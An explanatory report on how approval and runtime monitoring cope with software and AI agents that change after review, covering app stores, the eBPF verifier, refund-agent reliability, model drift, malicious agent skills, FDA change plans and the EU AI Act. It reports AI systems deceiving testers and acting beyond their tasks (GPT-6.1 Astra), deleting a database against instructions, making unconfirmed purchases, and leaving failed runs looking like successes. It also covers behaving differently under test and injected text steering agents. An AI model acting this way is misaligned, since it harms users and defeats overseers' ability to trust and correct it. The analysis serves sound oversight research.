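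These rules make it harder for another program to alter a downloaded file before the app loads it. The phone doesn't check who wrote the file or what it does. If an attacker replaced the game's update on its way to the phone, the game could still save the attacker's version, mark it as read-only and load it.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux checks a much smaller class of programs much more thoroughly. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, can run small extensions, such as ones that filter network traffic. A faulty extension could crash the whole machine, so a component called the eBPF verifier has to prove each one safe before the kernel runs it. The kernel has to construct this proof itself, whereas with proof-carrying code the developer supplies it.

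The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains that the verifier first checks the program's structure and then simulates its instructions along every possible path. It skips a path only if a situation it has already accepted covers that path. The simulation needs no real data because the verifier tracks the type and possible range of each value the program holds.

Suppose an extension reads the 13th and 14th bytes of each network packet. If a packet had only ten bytes, the extension would read memory it has no right to. The verifier rejects the extension unless the extension first checks that the packet has at least 14 bytes. On the branch where that check succeeds, the verifier records that 14 bytes are available and allows the read. The read then stays within the packet for every packet that arrives, which no number of successful test runs could establish.

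The verifier can give such guarantees because it accepts only limited programs. They must be certain to finish. They can call only the kernel functions listed for their type, and they get 512 bytes of stack (working memory), according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. The verifier stops after exploring a million instructions and rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe.

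*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to safe kernel extensions so that the verifier would accept them. In 27 of these cases, the developers had to split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. Another project, which speeds up a data cache, needed two programs in principle but had to use seven. The team searched specifically for such problems, so these cases don't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs.

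Some rejections are not the developer's fault. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a correct program that adds one to a number, which the verifier rejected because of how the compiler had translated it. Improving the verifier can prevent some of these mistaken rejections. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe programs that the current verifier rejects because of unsafe instructions in branches that can never run. An improved version accepted all five and took about 1.5% longer on average to check programs.

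A program can pass the verifier and still be untrustworthy in some ways. Jia and colleagues explain that the verifier is meant to prevent programming errors from crashing or freezing the kernel, and that normally only someone with full control of the machine installs extensions. Some diagnostic extensions can read any memory through an approved function, so one that collected private data could still pass.

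Jia and colleagues propose dropping the verifier for large extensions. In their system, Rex, developers write in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, whose compiler rules out many errors, and the kernel checks the rest at runtime. Rex uses a timer to stop any extension that runs for too long, rather than proving beforehand that it will finish. Rex can therefore accept programs that the verifier couldn't analyse, but it has to be able to stop them halfway and release whatever they were using.

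### Limits on code that has been loaded

On Android, code that an app loads later runs in the same sandbox as the rest of the app and has the same permissions. If the app has no permission to use the internet, neither Java code nor machine code loaded later can open a connection. But if a user let the card app read their contacts to address a birthday card, a library loaded six months later can read them too.

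| What arrives after approval | List of approved code | Read-only rule | Sandbox and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library that an attacker substituted during the download | Blocked | Not blocked | Runs with the app's permissions |
| Harmful library from the app's own developer | Blocked, unless a service approved it by mistake | Not blocked | Runs with the app's permissions |
| Script for the app's interpreter that copies the address book | Not checked | Not checked | Works if the user has shared the contacts |
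| Web page that imitates a bank's login page | Not checked | Not checked | Allowed |

The lower two rows are harder to deal with because the phone receives only data and the app uses only functions it is allowed to use.

### Scanning on the phone

Google Play Protect, the malware scanner built into most Android phones, checks apps after installation, whether or not they came from Google's store. Google says it scanned over 350 billion apps a day in 2025, up from more than 200 billion the year before. Google's protection against fraudulent apps covers 2.8 billion devices. If Play Protect runs on about as many, it scans around 125 apps per device per day, so nearly all scans must be repeat checks.

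The scanner identified over 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025, up from 13 million in 2024, according to Google. The increase could come from more malware, better detection or both. Neither figure includes apps from Google Play that turned harmful after approval, and Google doesn't say how many harmful apps the scanner missed.

Google also blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps in 2025. This protection applies when someone installs an app from a source such as a browser or messaging app, and the app requests a sensitive permission that fraudsters often abuse. Scammers sometimes persuade users over the phone to turn Play Protect off, so Google now prevents users from turning it off during a call.

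The scanner needs a definition of harm. Under Google's malware policy, an app is a backdoor if the code it loads extracts text messages. If Google has no reason to suspect bad intent, it treats an app's ability to run arbitrary code as a vulnerability and asks the developer to fix it. This is fair to honest developers, but some apps remain available until they do something harmful.

### Between harm and removal

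Google's rule for "hostile downloaders", apps that download harmful ones, shows how detection can depend on harm that has already happened. Unless Google has reason to believe an app was made to spread malware, it must observe at least 500 downloads by the app and find at least 5% of them harmful (at least 25 downloads) before it can act. A lower threshold would catch bad apps sooner, but also more file-sharing tools whose users had picked a few bad files.

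After a store removes a harmful app, installed copies may keep working, as the nudify apps did, until the phone blocks them or the user deletes them. Google says Play Protect neutralises threats by warning the user or blocking the app. A remote order to disable an app can reach many phones quickly, but not those that are offline. A mistaken order would disable a working app just as quickly.

Suppose the card app's server starts sending the script that copies address books, and 20,000 new people run it every hour. Someone notices after 10 hours, analysts need 5 more to confirm the problem, and the order to block the app takes 3 hours to reach the phones. By then the developer has 360,000 address books. Delivering the order in half the time would have protected 30,000 of them, and noticing the script in half the time would have protected 100,000.

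Disabling the app protects users who haven't run the script yet. It also limits harm that builds up gradually, such as small daily charges, but it can't undo the theft of an address book.

### What a monitor can enforce

To prevent the harm altogether, a monitor has to stop the app before the harmful step. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor sees every relevant step the program has taken and the one it is about to take, and it can stop the program. It can't see what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

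Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. If the program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and then tries to send another message, the monitor allows the first three steps and stops the program before the fourth. This requires no analysis of the program and no information about where its code came from.

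Rules of this kind are called safety properties. A run that breaks one does so after some finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. In symbols, every forbidden run σ has some i such that every run starting with σ[..i], the first i steps of σ, is also forbidden. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

Suppose the rule is that every card a user pays for is eventually sent. If a card hasn't gone out an hour after payment, the app hasn't broken the rule, because it could still send the card later. This is true however long the delay, so the monitor can never correctly report a violation. Stopping the app wouldn't enforce the rule either, because the card would then never be sent.

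A deadline makes the violation detectable. If the app has to send the card within 60 seconds, the monitor can detect at 61 seconds that it is late. But time keeps passing after the monitor stops the app, so stopping it can't prevent a missed deadline. This means that even some safety properties can't be enforced this way. A monitor that can also act for the app can do more in some cases, for example by refunding the payment.

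Secrecy causes a different problem. Suppose the card app sends its developer a single digit, and on one phone the digit is 2. This might be the number of the theme the user picked, or the app might send 2 if the user has a doctor among their contacts and 1 otherwise. The monitor observes the same step in both cases. Whether the digit reveals anything about the contacts depends on what the app would have sent if they had been different, and a single run doesn't contain this information.

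A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file. But that ban would also stop the card app from reading a picture and sending it to a friend, which is what people use the app for.

### Can runtime checks replace review?

Runtime checks apply to what actually happens on the phone, whatever the server sends or an AI model generates. For a rule like "never open the camera without permission", this is a convincing reason to rely on them instead of review, and a phone that enforces the rule protects users much better than a reviewer who tried the app before release.

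Monitoring works less well when no single action is recognisably bad. Suppose the phone lets the card app read 20 contacts an hour, which is plenty for sending cards. A script that stays within this limit can copy an address book of 500 people in 25 hours. A monitor that keeps a running total could also limit the app to 100 contacts a month, but somebody has to choose that number, and an honest user may need more around Christmas.

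Strict limits also produce false alarms. If a monitor examines 1,000 actions a day on each phone and wrongly stops 1 in 10,000, it will interrupt the average user once every ten days. Across a million phones, that is 100,000 false alarms a day. Many users would probably turn such a monitor off or approve every action it stopped.

Closer monitoring also slows the program. Schneider explains that a rule about every change inside a program could require a check at each instruction. Checking only the program's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file, is much faster because the system has to handle those requests anyway. But a monitor that checks only requests can't detect what the program does with the data between them. The monitor's designers also have to find every way a program could send a message, and make sure that the program can't alter the monitor.

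Privacy is harder to preserve when the harm depends on content. The nudify apps displayed a web page and uploaded a photo the user had chosen, as many harmless photo editors do. A monitor would have to examine the page or the photo to distinguish the nudify apps from the harmless ones. Even when a phone sends a company only hashes of installed apps, as Android 4.2 did, the company can learn which apps a person has.

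A reviewer can judge what an app ought to need, which the monitor can't work out from the app's actions alone. A greeting-card app, for example, needs to reach the friend who will receive the card but has no use for the other 499 contacts. Apple could approve the app on condition that it uses the contact picker. The phone would then enforce that condition on every script that arrived later, even though the reviewer couldn't have checked those scripts in advance.

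A reviewer who knows which limits the phone will enforce also has less to examine. If the app can't reach the address book, the reviewer doesn't have to search its code for ways it could misuse the address book. That leaves more time for questions a monitor can't settle, such as whether the app's description is honest and whether a subscription is easy to cancel.

How much review and runtime checks catch together depends on whether they miss the same apps. If review misses 20% of harmful apps, runtime checks miss 30%, and their failures are independent, 6% will get past both. If every app that gets past review also gets past the runtime checks, the combined miss rate is 20%, the same as with review alone. Both could easily miss an app that shows reviewers a language tutor and later shows users a forbidden web page.

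## What is still undecided about an AI agent when it is approved?

Suppose the company behind the greeting-card app also prints and posts cards, and sets up an AI agent to handle refunds. A reviewer tests the agent in November and approves it. In January a customer writes that a $30 box of Christmas cards arrived on the 3rd and asks for the money back. The agent can refund the order, refuse, or pass the case to an employee. Its choice depends partly on information that did not exist in November, such as the customer's message.

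### The parts of a refund agent

The central part of an AI agent is the model, a large file of numbers used to calculate how likely each possible continuation of a text is. An ordinary program sends the model the text of the case. If the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step.

The company writes standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every case. They might tell the agent to refund late orders of up to $50 and pass larger ones to an employee. The agent uses tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A model picks a tool by matching the request against each tool's written description, as *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) explains. Rewording a description can therefore change what the agent does, even if the tool works as before.

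The rest of the text arrives during the case. It includes the customer's message, documents the agent retrieves (such as the refund policy and the delivery record), and often a memory of notes the agent saved from earlier cases. If the company rents the model from a provider, the agent also has parts the company may never see. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the provider's instructions, the filters around the model and the rules for routing requests, all of which the provider can change without changing the model itself.

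| Part | What a reviewer can pin down | What can change or arrive later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact file if the company runs its own copy, otherwise usually a name | Changes to a hosted model, or its replacement |
| Standing instructions | The full text | Edits by the company or the provider |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and permissions | New descriptions, and new programs behind them |
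| Retrieved documents | The copies in use that day | Edited policies, new orders, outside web pages |
| Memory | Its contents at the start, often nothing | Everything the agent saves |
| Customer's request | Sample requests | The real ones |
| Random sampling | The settings | The result of each draw |

The parts a reviewer can read are often short. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a test retail agent with a 945-word policy, nine documents and 33 tools, 16 of which could change the shop's records. A typical task took four or five actions, so there are far too many possible sequences to test every one, as with the card app's functions.

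### Why the same request can lead to different actions

Suppose the company freezes every part it controls, and the customer sends the same message twice. The agent may still refund the order the first time and refuse the refund the second time, because most systems draw each piece of the model's output at random.

The model gives every possible next piece of text i a score zᵢ. It draws piece i with probability e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all pieces j, where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If "refund" scores 2, "refuse" scores 1, and these are the only options, the agent refunds the order 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always draws the option with the higher score. Real models draw fragments of words rather than whole actions, so one case can involve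 hundreds of draws.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating slightly (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the computer rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. When two options are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the agent then builds its next step on a different result.

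Better engineering could remove this variation too and make the agent repeatable, but the reviewer still wouldn't know how it would respond to a message nobody has written yet. Small differences in wording can matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that many models coped well with technical faults but did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

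### Eight refunds in a row

If the agent handles a certain refund correctly in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that it gets eight in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 99% per run, the probability is 92%.

This calculation works for one task with a fixed success rate, but it can be very inaccurate when the rate is an average over many tasks. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at a tenth also averages 90%, yet it will succeed at those nine eight times in a row.

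To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues wrote 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and had each model attempt every task 20 times. A simulated customer supplied details when the agent asked. A run counted as a success only if the company's records ended up exactly right, with no missing or extra changes.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
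|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, passed 48% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had succeeded at its average rate on every task, it would have had a 0.03% chance of passing any given task 20 times in a row.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average score, so a reviewer who ran each task once would probably rate them similarly. But about 78% of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were on tasks it passed every time, compared with 23% of Kimi-K3's. A single success is therefore much better evidence of reliability for GPT-6 Astra than for Kimi-K3, and the reviewer can learn this only by repeating the tests. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%, compared with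 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure.

Repeating a whole test and comparing the totals isn't enough either, because results on individual tasks can change while the total stays the same. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer screen, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. The model passed 52.5% both times, but about 48 tasks had a different result in the second run, with as many getting worse as better. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks succeeded at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them succeeded every time.

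The reviewer also has to check the shop's records, because a failed run often looks like a successful one. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures and found that in 81% of them the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 43%, the records contained a change the task did not call for.

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times each, with the temperature set to zero where the model supported it. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Consistency stayed low even among the newest models. Overall reliability, which also covers how well agents handle disturbances and predict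 their own success, improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much faster.

The agents in this study tended to use the same kinds of action each time, but in different orders. The news reader that Wang and colleagues got through Apple's review needed a server to supply a new order of actions, whereas an agent can produce one on its own.

The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The 26 tasks are a small sample, and another AI model judged the violations. All these figures could soon be out of date as better models appear, so the card company would do best to run its own refund cases many times on the model it intends to use.

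### When the model changes

A reviewer who has done all this knows how reliable one version of the agent is. If the card company rents its model, the provider can change or withdraw that version.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured this problem by having AI models decide how much an imaginary fund should invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tried to retest them a year later. Providers had shut down two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the first test. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect on the amount invested was about four fifths as large as before.

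The prompts were exactly the same, so wording cannot explain the difference. Facchini attributes it to a change in how OpenAI served the model, but could not identify the cause. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes in their documents, so an audit meant to last a year could expire early even if the fund did nothing.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 hosted versions of models every hour for more than four months and comparing the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the hosted versions, at 7 of 10 providers. None were at OpenAI, but the monitoring ended in 2025, so GPT-4.1 could have changed later.

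That is 0.86 changes a year for each hosted model. If changes occurred at random at this rate, about 42% of hosted models would go a year without one. The rate varied widely, from zero at some providers to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. The method detects differences but not their causes, so some changes may have been harmless, such as a move to new hardware. Two providers declined to give details when the team asked about suspected changes.

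An unchanged model name is poor evidence that the model is unchanged. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases over 19 months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers also offer dated names for versions that are meant to stay fixed, but GPT-4.1 had a dated name in Facchini's study.

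An iPhone can recompute an app's hash because it has the file. The card company never receives a rented model's file, so it has to trust the provider about which model answered. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in use was the one in the published safety tests. They note that Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash. The card company could also run a downloadable model on its own computers. It could then keep the file unchanged and check it, but it could not do the same for the messages and documents that reach the model.

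### When the tools change

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs, called servers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, studied the release histories of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. In a separate weekly check of servers that run on other people's computers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

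A modified tool can be worse than a server that stops working, because the change is harder to notice. Suppose the maker of the card company's refund tool changes the amount field from cents to dollars. An agent that still enters 3000 for the $30 box of cards will refund $3,000, although neither the model nor its instructions have changed.

To measure the effect on agents, the team had an AI model alter tools to imitate real updates, then compared how 12 models performed on 201 tasks before and after the changes. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing unnecessary ones made little difference. Real updates could be less disruptive than these simulated ones, especially if a tool's maker warns its users.

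MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool is still the one somebody approved, according to *MCP-38* (2026). *MCP-38* recommends storing a hash of each approved description and asking for new approval when the description changes. This would detect a new description of the refund tool, but not a change in the program behind the tool if the description stayed the same.

### Audits of agent skills

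Agents can also gain new abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of work. The card company might install one for handling complaints. Online marketplaces for skills grew quickly after Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. By 9 March 2026, one marketplace, Skills.sh, listed 86,800 skills, according to *Context Matters* (2026).

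*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found high-severity problems in 5.2%. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that 26.1% of the same sample had at least one vulnerability. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) covered 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, at least 8 of which were in skills still available when the report came out. The largest of these audits, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), began with 98,380 skills from two registries. An automatic search flagged 4,287, and the team ran all of them in isolated test environments. After reviewing the results by hand, they confirmed that 157 were malicious.

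| Audit | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | At least one critical security issue | 13.4% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9% at most |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious after running | 0.16% |

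The highest share is about 160 times the lowest, mainly because the audits counted different things. A vulnerability can be unintentional, such as a script that handles a password carelessly. Only 1 in 27 of the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues flagged proved malicious. But 0.16% is a minimum, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills it didn't flag, and tests of at most a minute could miss behaviour that starts later.

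The marketplaces differ too. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by the technology company Cisco that more than 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub, another marketplace. ClawHub had 18,412 skills by 9 March, and 800 would have been about 4% of those. A few prolific publishers can also distort a rate. One was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed.

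These audits are weak evidence against review before release, because the two registries in the largest audit did no review. Many of the malicious skills had harmful scripts or instructions in the published package, where a competent reviewer could have found them. The registries removed all 157 once the team reported them, and marketplaces have since begun to scan skills automatically. But skills can still change after approval. Skills.sh lists skills stored in their authors' own online folders, so an author could edit a skill after a scan.

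### How far the comparison with apps goes

An app with an interpreter can do whatever its scripts specify, within its permissions. A model is in effect an interpreter for ordinary language. The refund agent is supposed to follow the policy it retrieves, so text that arrives after approval must be able to serve as instructions. But the customer's message and the delivery company's web page also reach the model as text. Developers can train a model to give these sources less authority, but they can't yet guarantee that it always will.

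Agents, like apps, also depend on outside services. The nudify apps became harmful when a server sent them a different web page, and an MCP server can change what an agent reads or does. The experience of the app stores applies well to this part of the problem.

The comparison is weaker on intent. Most of the apps that turned harmful after approval had a dishonest developer or buyer behind them, or an attacker who had replaced some code, but an agent can do harm even when everyone involved is honest. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's confirmation.

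This makes two of the stores' methods less useful. Apple requires developers to disclose hidden features, but nobody at the card company knows in November that the agent will misread a delivery date in January. Apple also threatens to expel developers who deceive it. A similar threat might persuade the card company to test its agent more thoroughly, but it can't deter a mistake that nobody planned.

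An agent's harmful action may not involve any new code either. A wrong refund goes through the same approved tool as a correct one, and only the order number or amount differs. A phone that checks code as an app loads it would find nothing to check. Some agents do write and run programs, but they may finish writing a program only seconds before running it. The card company can inspect the request to the tool in every case. If the agent asks to refund $3,000 on a $30 order, an ordinary program can compare the two numbers and block the refund.

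Agents are easier to supervise than apps in one respect. A provider that hosts an agent handles every message, document and tool request that passes through the model, whereas an app store sees little of what an app does on someone's phone. The provider could record all of this, look for the same mistake across thousands of customers and stop every copy of the agent at once.

The provider may still miss failures. In 67% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent had changed records, ended the conversation normally and received no error from the last tool it used. A provider that saw only the conversation could easily have taken these runs for successes. The card company can see its own records but not the provider's filters or routing. To find out why a refund went wrong, the two companies may have to share logs that contain customers' names and purchases.

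Central control lets the provider correct a fault for everyone within minutes, but it also makes the reviewer's job harder, because the provider can change the model just as quickly after approval.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing before release can still prevent a great deal of harm. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite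 Meet the Bar'*, Ray, 2026).

OpenAI could find these faults before release because they were already in the model and appeared in tests. The testers didn't need to know which customers would write to which company in January. A few clear faults may be enough to reject a model, but thousands of clean runs still leave the uncertainty described earlier. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a bad result more informative than a good one.

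The case shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release, even when the developer has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It doesn't show how often OpenAI's tests miss a fault, since it concerns one model that failed them. Stopping the release also protected more people than a review of one agent could, because other companies would probably have built agents on GPT-6.1 Astra. A business like the card company would have tested whether its agent refunded the right amount, not whether the model deceived its testers.

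## How do existing approval systems treat products that change?

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra dealt with faults the model already had. Other fields have had to deal with products that change after they pass a review, or that behave differently in use. The United States lets makers of medical devices get future changes approved in advance, and the European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change. Aircraft designers can add a simple backup they can fully verify to a control system they can't. Car regulators added road tests after Volkswagen cheated on laboratory tests. Each arrangement depends on an assumption about the product that may not hold for an AI agent.

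### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer generally has to resubmit the device before making a significant change. This approach suits an artificial hip better than an AI model, which its developer may want to retrain whenever more data becomes available.

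In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer can submit this plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without seeking authorisation again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

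Caption Health, an American company, has such a plan for software that estimates the ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. A doctor decides whether to accept the software's estimate. In a study of 186 examinations from three institutions, the software's estimates differed from experts' by 7.2 percentage points, within the limit of 9.2. The difference was measured as a root mean square, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

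The FDA authorised the plan in February 2023. The plan allows four kinds of change, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*. Caption Health may train the model on more data, add new ultrasound views, improve how the software carries out its core calculations, and make it faster.

Suppose the company retrains the model on 10,000 new recordings. It must then compare the new version's estimates with experts' measurements on a separate set of test recordings, and the error must stay within the 9.2-point limit. A minimum share of the test recordings must be new, and the company may use the same set for the same purpose only a limited number of times. Otherwise it could keep trying new versions until one passed by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, there is a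 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass.

If the new version passes, Caption Health locks the model so it doesn't keep learning in hospitals. The company releases the same version across the country, updates the manual and asks every customer to upgrade.

A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission. In a January 2025 webinar on the guidance, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug does, because the plan doesn't mention a dose change. A planned change that fails its tests will probably need a new submission too. The FDA can seize devices or seek a court order if a manufacturer departs from its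 plan.

A fixed limit leaves some room for a device to get worse. A new version of Caption Health's software with an error of 8.5 points would meet the 9.2-point limit, even though the original's error was 7.2. The FDA also expects planned changes to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the impact assessment should compare each new version with the unmodified device.

After a planned change, most of the checking falls to the manufacturer. The FDA's webinar slides list a plan for monitoring the device among the things a protocol should cover. Monitoring matters even if nothing changes, because the device may have had a fault from the start. In May 2021, before the plan existed, Caption Health told customers that one version of its software could include the wrong video frames and give inaccurate estimates. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction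 Software* (2021) lists 15 affected systems. The company phoned its customers and asked them to review every estimate carefully until it had updated their systems. The maker of an app with a million users couldn't phone them all, and few of them could check the app's output as a cardiologist can.

The plan depends on the manufacturer being able to list its changes and test each one. Caption Health can do both because its software performs one task, and experts can measure the right answer. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use. In June 2026, the agency added the conditions for this type of device to its regulations in the Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026). Other makers of such software must also document their planned changes,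 assess the risks and explain how users will learn about updates.

### The EU AI Act: recognising a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. The card company's refund agent probably isn't one. But if the company developed a second agent to rank job applicants, it would be that agent's provider and would have to carry out a conformity assessment before using it, to show that the agent meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, providers do this assessment themselves.

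Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Correcting a spelling mistake on the agent's login page wouldn't count. An unplanned switch to a model that ranks applicants less accurately could count, as could using the agent to decide whom to dismiss.

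Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that the FDA reviews Caption Health's list of changes, while the card company would usually assess its own.

It's also unclear how far the exception covers agents. An agent that saves notes from earlier cases may act differently next month, even though nobody has retrained its model. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as continuing to learn.

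Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, to check whether it still complies. National authorities supervise most providers, but the European Commission's AI Office usually supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Office would therefore generally supervise an applicant-ranking agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise the card company's agent, which is built on a rented model.

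That regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). So in December 2026 the card company doesn't yet have to reassess its agent under the Act after a substantial modification. The amendments kept the monitoring duty, but the Commission will publish guidance with a template instead of a binding form, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start.

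Other parts of the Act already apply, and national authorities have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The network of nudify apps couldn't escape the ban by showing reviewers a language tutor, because the ban doesn't depend on what reviewers saw.

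The rule on substantial modifications, by contrast, works only if somebody notices the change. A company that rents its model might not notice, because the model can change while its name stays the same, as GPT-4.1 apparently did in Facchini's study.

### Aviation: handing control to a safe backup

Runtime assurance is a design method, not an approval procedure, but it reduces how much of the system a reviewer has to trust. In one common design, called Simplex, a complex controller normally flies an aircraft while a monitor watches for danger. If danger is imminent, a switch hands control to a simpler backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version in which engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the complex controller. For example, in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed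 manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

A monitor of the kind Schneider studied can only stop a program. Stopping an aircraft's controls in flight wouldn't make anyone safer, so something else has to take over.

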